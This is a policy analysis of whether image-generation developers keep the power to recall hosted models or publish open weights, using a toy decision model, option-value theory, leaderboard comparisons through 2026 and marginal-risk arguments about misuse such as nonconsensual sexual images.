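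*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compares posts on a large online freelance marketplace for work that AI could easily do with posts for work that it could not. After image generators came out in 2022, posts for image-creation jobs fell by about 17% relative to the comparison group. The comparison makes it less likely that a general slump explains the fall. However, the data end in 2023, when the models were much weaker than they are now, and short freelance jobs may be easier to replace than long commissions.

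Artists' own reports are consistent with this. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. Illustrators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Neither measurement can separate the effect of hosted models from that of open ones, because both kinds reached the public at about the same time. The power of recall is unlikely to help much. A publisher that pays a few cents to generate a book cover has broken no rule, so the developer has no reason to close its account.

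A hosted service can offer artists some protection against imitation. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, but users of open weights can train an add-on to copy such a style. Most commissions, however, do not depend on a famous name. An illustrator who draws vegetables for recipe books still loses the work if the publisher uses a model to generate a watercolour of a leek.

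## When the power to recall is worth more than openness

A developer choosing between staged and open release has to compare the harm a recall could prevent with the benefits openness could bring. Nobody has measured either well enough to settle the question, but a small calculation with invented numbers can show which facts matter most.

### A decision model with invented numbers

Suppose people use a text-to-image model for T periods. With probability q, the model is harmful and does h units of harm in each period. The developer finds this out at the end of period one. If the model is hosted, the developer can then recall it, which stops a share r of the later harm. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model, but openness adds g units of benefit in each period, including the value of outsiders finding flaws.

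value of recall = q × r × h × (T − 1)

value of openness = g × T

If q = 0.1, h = 50, r = 0.8, T = 10 and g = 3, recall is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 × 9 = 36 and openness is worth 3 × 10 = 30. Recall is worth more here, but small changes to these values can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Recall | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 30 |
| The developer takes two more periods to act | 28 | 30 |
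| A recall stops half of the later harm instead of 80% | 22.5 | 30 |
| Hosted use reveals the harm only half the time | 18 | 30 |
| An equivalent open rival appears at the start of period three | 4 | 6 |
| The same rival appears at the start of period seven | 20 | 18 |

A slow developer loses the advantage quickly, because each period of delay reduces it by 4 units. A company that would hesitate as X did over Grok should place little value on its ability to recall its model.

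In the rows with a rival, we assume that both gains end when the rival appears, since abusers can switch to it and researchers can study it. An early rival favours openness because the benefits of openness start in period one, while a recall prevents no abuse until period two. In this example, the two gains are equal (12 each) if the rival arrives at the start of period five.

In reality, some of each gain would survive. Many people who misuse a popular app wouldn't bother to install something else, and studying the rival wouldn't reveal all the flaws of the original. If the same share m of each gain survives a rival that appears at the start of period three, recall is worth 4 + 32m and openness 6 + 24m. Recall is ahead again once m exceeds a quarter.

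The model leaves out who bears the harm. It adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, but a woman whose classmate makes a sexual picture of her gains nothing from better research on image models. Someone who thinks harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count double would set h at 100, which makes recall worth 72. A developer that counts only its own losses will set h too low.

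The case for keeping the power to recall also assumes that the developer will learn about the harm whether the release is staged or open. The developer might learn of some flaws, such as a poisoned text encoder, only if outsiders have the files. A developer that withheld the files could still recall the model but would not know it had a reason to.

### The value of waiting

The developer can host the model in period one and publish the weights later, but it cannot recall the weights once they are published. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's work the same year.

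Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea with a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Developing it is irreversible. The owner doesn't know how valuable either use will be in the second period, but finds out when that period starts. If P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

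option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is what an owner gets by waiting to learn which use is better before choosing, and the second is what they get by committing in advance. The first is never smaller, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. The result also holds for owners who don't mind risk.

Publishing weights is like developing the land. In the invented example, suppose the developer hosts the model for one period and then decides. If the model proves harmful, the developer recalls it, which is worth 36 on average, as before. If it proves harmless, which has a 90% chance, the developer publishes it and gains 3 in each of the remaining nine periods:

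36 + 0.9 × 3 × 9 = 60.3

This is far better than publishing at once (30) or hosting the model permanently (36). Almost all of the advantage comes from learning. If the developer waited a period, learned nothing and then published, it would get 27, less than the 30 from publishing at once. On Fisher's definition, the option value is 60.3 − 27 = 33.3, assuming the developer would not withdraw a model without evidence of harm.

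The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This is a problem for image models because a developer that hosts one learns what people do with filters in place and a company watching, but learns much less about what they would do with the weights, such as training add-ons to depict their neighbours. A developer that publishes after a quiet year of hosting has learned something, but perhaps not enough to justify the 60.3.

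Waiting can also do lasting damage. In the OECD's example, a government that waits for better climate science avoids wasting money but lets the planet warm. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rica's forests in which option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. The same could easily be true here, since nobody knows h or g to within a factor of ten.

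### Rivals in 2022

OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. By June, DALL-E Mini (later renamed Craiyon), a free and much cruder imitation, had become very popular. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four and a half months after the preview began. If one period in the model lasts about two months, this timing is close to the case in which a rival appears at the start of period three.

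Whether Stable Diffusion was equivalent depends on what somebody wanted from it. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by asking people which of two pictures they prefer without telling them which model made each. It gives DALL-E 2 a score of 542 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 a score of 455. On the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer DALL-E 2's picture about 62% of the time:

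1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−87/400)) ≈ 0.62

Stable Diffusion was somewhat worse than DALL-E 2 for ordinary users, but much better for someone who wanted sexual pictures of celebrities, because DALL-E 2 refused to make them. After Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, recalling DALL-E 2 would have done little to stop that person.

OpenAI dropped its waitlist on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests that competition played a part, as does Miles Brundage's remark that some colleagues were keen to release because others were catching up. But OpenAI had begun expanding access to a million more people in July, before anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and its September announcement didn't mention rivals.

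Competition probably hastened the end of the waitlist, though the evidence is circumstantial. Craiyon may have mattered as much as Stable Diffusion, because it showed, before OpenAI's big expansion in July, how many people wanted such a tool. If rivals did speed OpenAI up, they reduced the value of staged release both by giving abusers an alternative and by leaving OpenAI less time to learn.

### How close open models are in late 2026

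By September 2026, the top 17 entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking were hosted models from seven companies that had not published the weights. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 led with 1,195 points. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 18th with 1,035. The 160-point gap means that people would prefer the OpenAI model's picture to Qwen-Image-2.1's about 72% of the time.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
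|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | Private | 1,195 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Private | 1,100 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Open | 1,035 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | September 2025 | Private | 1,028 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | June 2026 | Open | 1,011 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | Private | 1,010 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | Open | 1,000 |

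Qwen-Image-2.1 roughly matched the best hosted model from September 2025 but not the best one from November 2025, so open models were about 10 to 12 months behind hosted ones on this measure.

Developers have released several open-weight models since then. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind Flux, published a small one in October. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the model beat larger open models and two closed ones, Ideogram V4.5 and FLUX.2 [pro], in the company's own tests. FLUX.2 [pro] scored only 1,002 on the independent ranking, so beating it doesn't put the new model near the top.

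In November, the Chinese company MiniMax released H3-Image, which immediately ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis for both making and editing pictures (爱范儿, *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜*, 2026). MiniMax hoped the model would help narrow the gap with leading proprietary models, which implies that a gap remained. The rankings on Arena, which also come from blind votes, suggest a gap too. In the last week of November, the highest-placed Chinese image model there was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in 11th place (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026), so any Chinese open-weight models on the list must have ranked lower.

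Nvidia's figures for Nemotron-Labs-Image, also from November, look closer. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) lists five tests on which Nvidia's best results beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2, including one by 86.0 to 83.2, and two on which they trailed. But these results are for Nvidia's full framework, and the published model is only one part of it. Kowalski's *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image Weights for Research* (2026) separately lists the comparisons that used only the published model. OpenAI had also replaced GPT Image 2 by then.

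Nvidia's suggested setup uses four data-centre graphics processors, which few people own. Qwen-Image-2.1 is a more practical rival to hosted services. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that it can run on a home graphics card from 2020 and produce a picture in under 30 seconds.

If a harm needs the best available quality, a lag of 10 to 12 months gives a hosted developer some time in which recall has its full value. Faking a detailed document convincingly might need that quality, but making sexual pictures of real people doesn't. Thorn found that offenders who sexually abuse children still preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, although it came last of the 165 entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking. An adequate open rival has existed for that kind of misuse since 2022, so a recall can still take away mostly convenience and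 reach, though these can matter a great deal, as they did in Grok's case.

### What one more release adds

The effect of rivals suggests a more general test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what closed models or older technology already allow. Their test has six steps, which they work through for sexual images made without consent:

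1. **Describe the threat.** Individuals and groups alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools for this. A bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns across websites.
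4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the result, it is much easier to use than Photoshop.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Websites can still crack down on versions made for abuse.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released.

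They concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for such images, but judged the added risk to be low for software that automatically finds security holes. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, so people on both sides had been arguing from partial evidence.

In the decision model, the marginal test reduces h, and the same reasoning applies to the benefits of openness, g. If existing tools would cause 30 of the 50 units of harm anyway, only 20 count against the new model, and recall is worth 14.4 instead of 36. Openness looks clearly better if a developer still counts its full value of 30, but that comparison is inconsistent because it applies the test only to the harm. Researchers can already study dozens of open image models, so one more adds less than the first did. If g falls in the same proportion as the harm, from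 3 to 1.2, openness is worth 12, and recall is ahead again.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not a complete method for deciding on a release. It provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

#### When each release excuses the next

Repeated use of the test can also let harm accumulate, because each open release becomes part of what already exists and the next developer can say that its own model adds very little. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that increases harm by 5%, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

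One reply is that the reasoning is still correct for each developer, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if a nearly identical one is already on thousands of computers, however it got there. The reply is fair for a near-copy but weak for a model that is noticeably better or easier to use.

A better reply is to change the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, such as releasing the same model through a programming interface. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief in which closed models are one possible baseline. A developer can then compare open weights with hosting, which is the choice it actually faces. This baseline doesn't rise automatically with each open release, but it doesn't remove the problem completely, because abusers turned away by the hosted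 version could still use older open models.

A regulator could also add up the harm since a fixed date, which would reveal the 63% even if no single developer had caused much of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports testing again after release, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and a comparison on launch day cannot determine how much harm will follow. It also recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, which no open image model had done as of September 2026. The paper adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so the test is still mostly a proposal.

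### The case for opening early

A steady benefit of 3 per period may understate the value of openness, because part of that value is political and hard to count in repaired flaws. When one company hosts a popular model, it decides what millions of people may depict. OpenAI barred all DALL-E 2 users from picturing ballot boxes and protests, and Google stopped every Gemini user from making pictures of people. Kapoor and colleagues argue that decisions like these should reflect more than one company's view, and that open weights let others set different limits. A cartoonist whose government pressures American or Chinese technology companies has good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off.

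The market for the best models is already concentrated. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and ByteDance made all 17 models ranked above the best open one. If nobody published weights, a few companies like these would control nearly all serious image generation, and each could raise prices or tighten its rules with little risk of losing users.

Open weights also help independent researchers. Generating 96,000 pictures, as *Stable Bias* did, would cost about $20,000 at the price Artificial Analysis lists for GPT Image 2.5, and about $1,150 with FLUX.2 [dev]. Researchers with their own hardware could run the open model for little more than the cost of electricity. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosted services tend to block the outputs that some safety researchers need to study. Open weights also let outsiders repeat old experiments and build repairs such as concept erasure.

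There are good reasons to want this early. Lessons from a weak model can shape the stronger ones that follow, and a mistake with a weak model should do less harm. The effects of a long delay can also be hard to reverse. While a company that hosts its model waits, it gains customers and collects records of what they ask for, and Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally lack such records. By the time the company is satisfied that openness is safe, its lead may be too large for anyone to challenge. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where waiting does irreversible harm just as acting can.

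These arguments are strongest where the main concern is bias, copying or control by a few companies. They are weaker for sexual abuse. Opening Stable Diffusion 1.5 early was a mistake that did considerable harm, even though the model was weak. Open weights also don't guarantee everything their supporters want. Kapoor and colleagues concede that weights alone provide no certain information about the training data or working conditions behind a model, and are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply the chips.

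### Arrangements that seek both benefits

In the invented example, a developer would like to keep the 36 from recall and still get part of the 30 from openness. Several arrangements are meant to allow this.

| Arrangement | What it keeps | What it loses | Has an image developer used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for vetted researchers | White-box testing; the choice to cancel a public release | Recall, if anyone leaks the weights; most of the public's help | Yes: Stability AI, with leaks |
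| Research interface | Recall; tests with the filters off | Full control by the researchers; private use | Not in a full form, it seems |
| Opening after a delay | Recall at first; openness later | Recall after publication; early outside research | Yes: Black Forest Labs, with a smaller model |
| Opening older or weaker models | Recall of the best model; some white-box research | Deep testing of the model most people use | Yes: Alibaba |

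Sharing weights with researchers works only if the group is small and careful, as Stability AI's leak showed. A licence can't replace choosing the recipients. Nvidia allows only non-commercial research and evaluation with Nemotron-Labs-Image, but anybody can download it (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*). A ban on commercial use is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to make abusive pictures at home.

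Commercial licensing is a related approach. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers companies licenses to Flux weights, which they can train further and run on their own computers. The developer knows who these customers are and can hold them to a contract. But each customer adds a risk that the weights will leak, and companies that license a model for product catalogues have little reason to test it for racism.

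A research interface would keep the weights on the developer's servers but let approved outsiders switch off the filters, keep using a fixed version, generate pictures in bulk at low cost and search the training data. That would be enough for most bias audits and for finding copied training pictures. The developer could still recall the model, but it could also watch the researchers' work and end their access when the results became embarrassing, so an independent body would need to control access. This looks like the most promising of the four options for a developer whose main worry is misuse, yet image developers have done surprisingly little with it.

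Opening after a delay comes closest to the 60.3 in the example. Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3 Image at the start of October 2026, and *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on 2 October that open weights would follow within weeks. The company published a smaller version on 15 October. Two weeks is too short to study much. Waiting also has option value only if the developer might change its mind, so a company gives up part of that value when it announces the opening before seeing how people use the model. OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 was closer to the theory, although each stage was irreversible.

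Alibaba offered its strongest image model, Qwen-Image-3.0, without open weights in July 2026, then published the weights of the lower-scoring Qwen-Image-2.1 in September. Outsiders can learn a lot from the weaker model, but their findings may not apply to the stronger one, just as an audit of one version of Stable Diffusion would have been a poor guide to the next.

Developers could also publish models they have retired. DALL-E 2 scores 542 on Artificial Analysis' ranking, close to the 548 of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has been available for download since 2022. Publishing DALL-E 2 now would therefore add very little to what abusers can already do, and it would let outsiders repeat the red team's test using prompts for prisoners and angry men. OpenAI would first have to check whether the weights could reveal private pictures from the training data.
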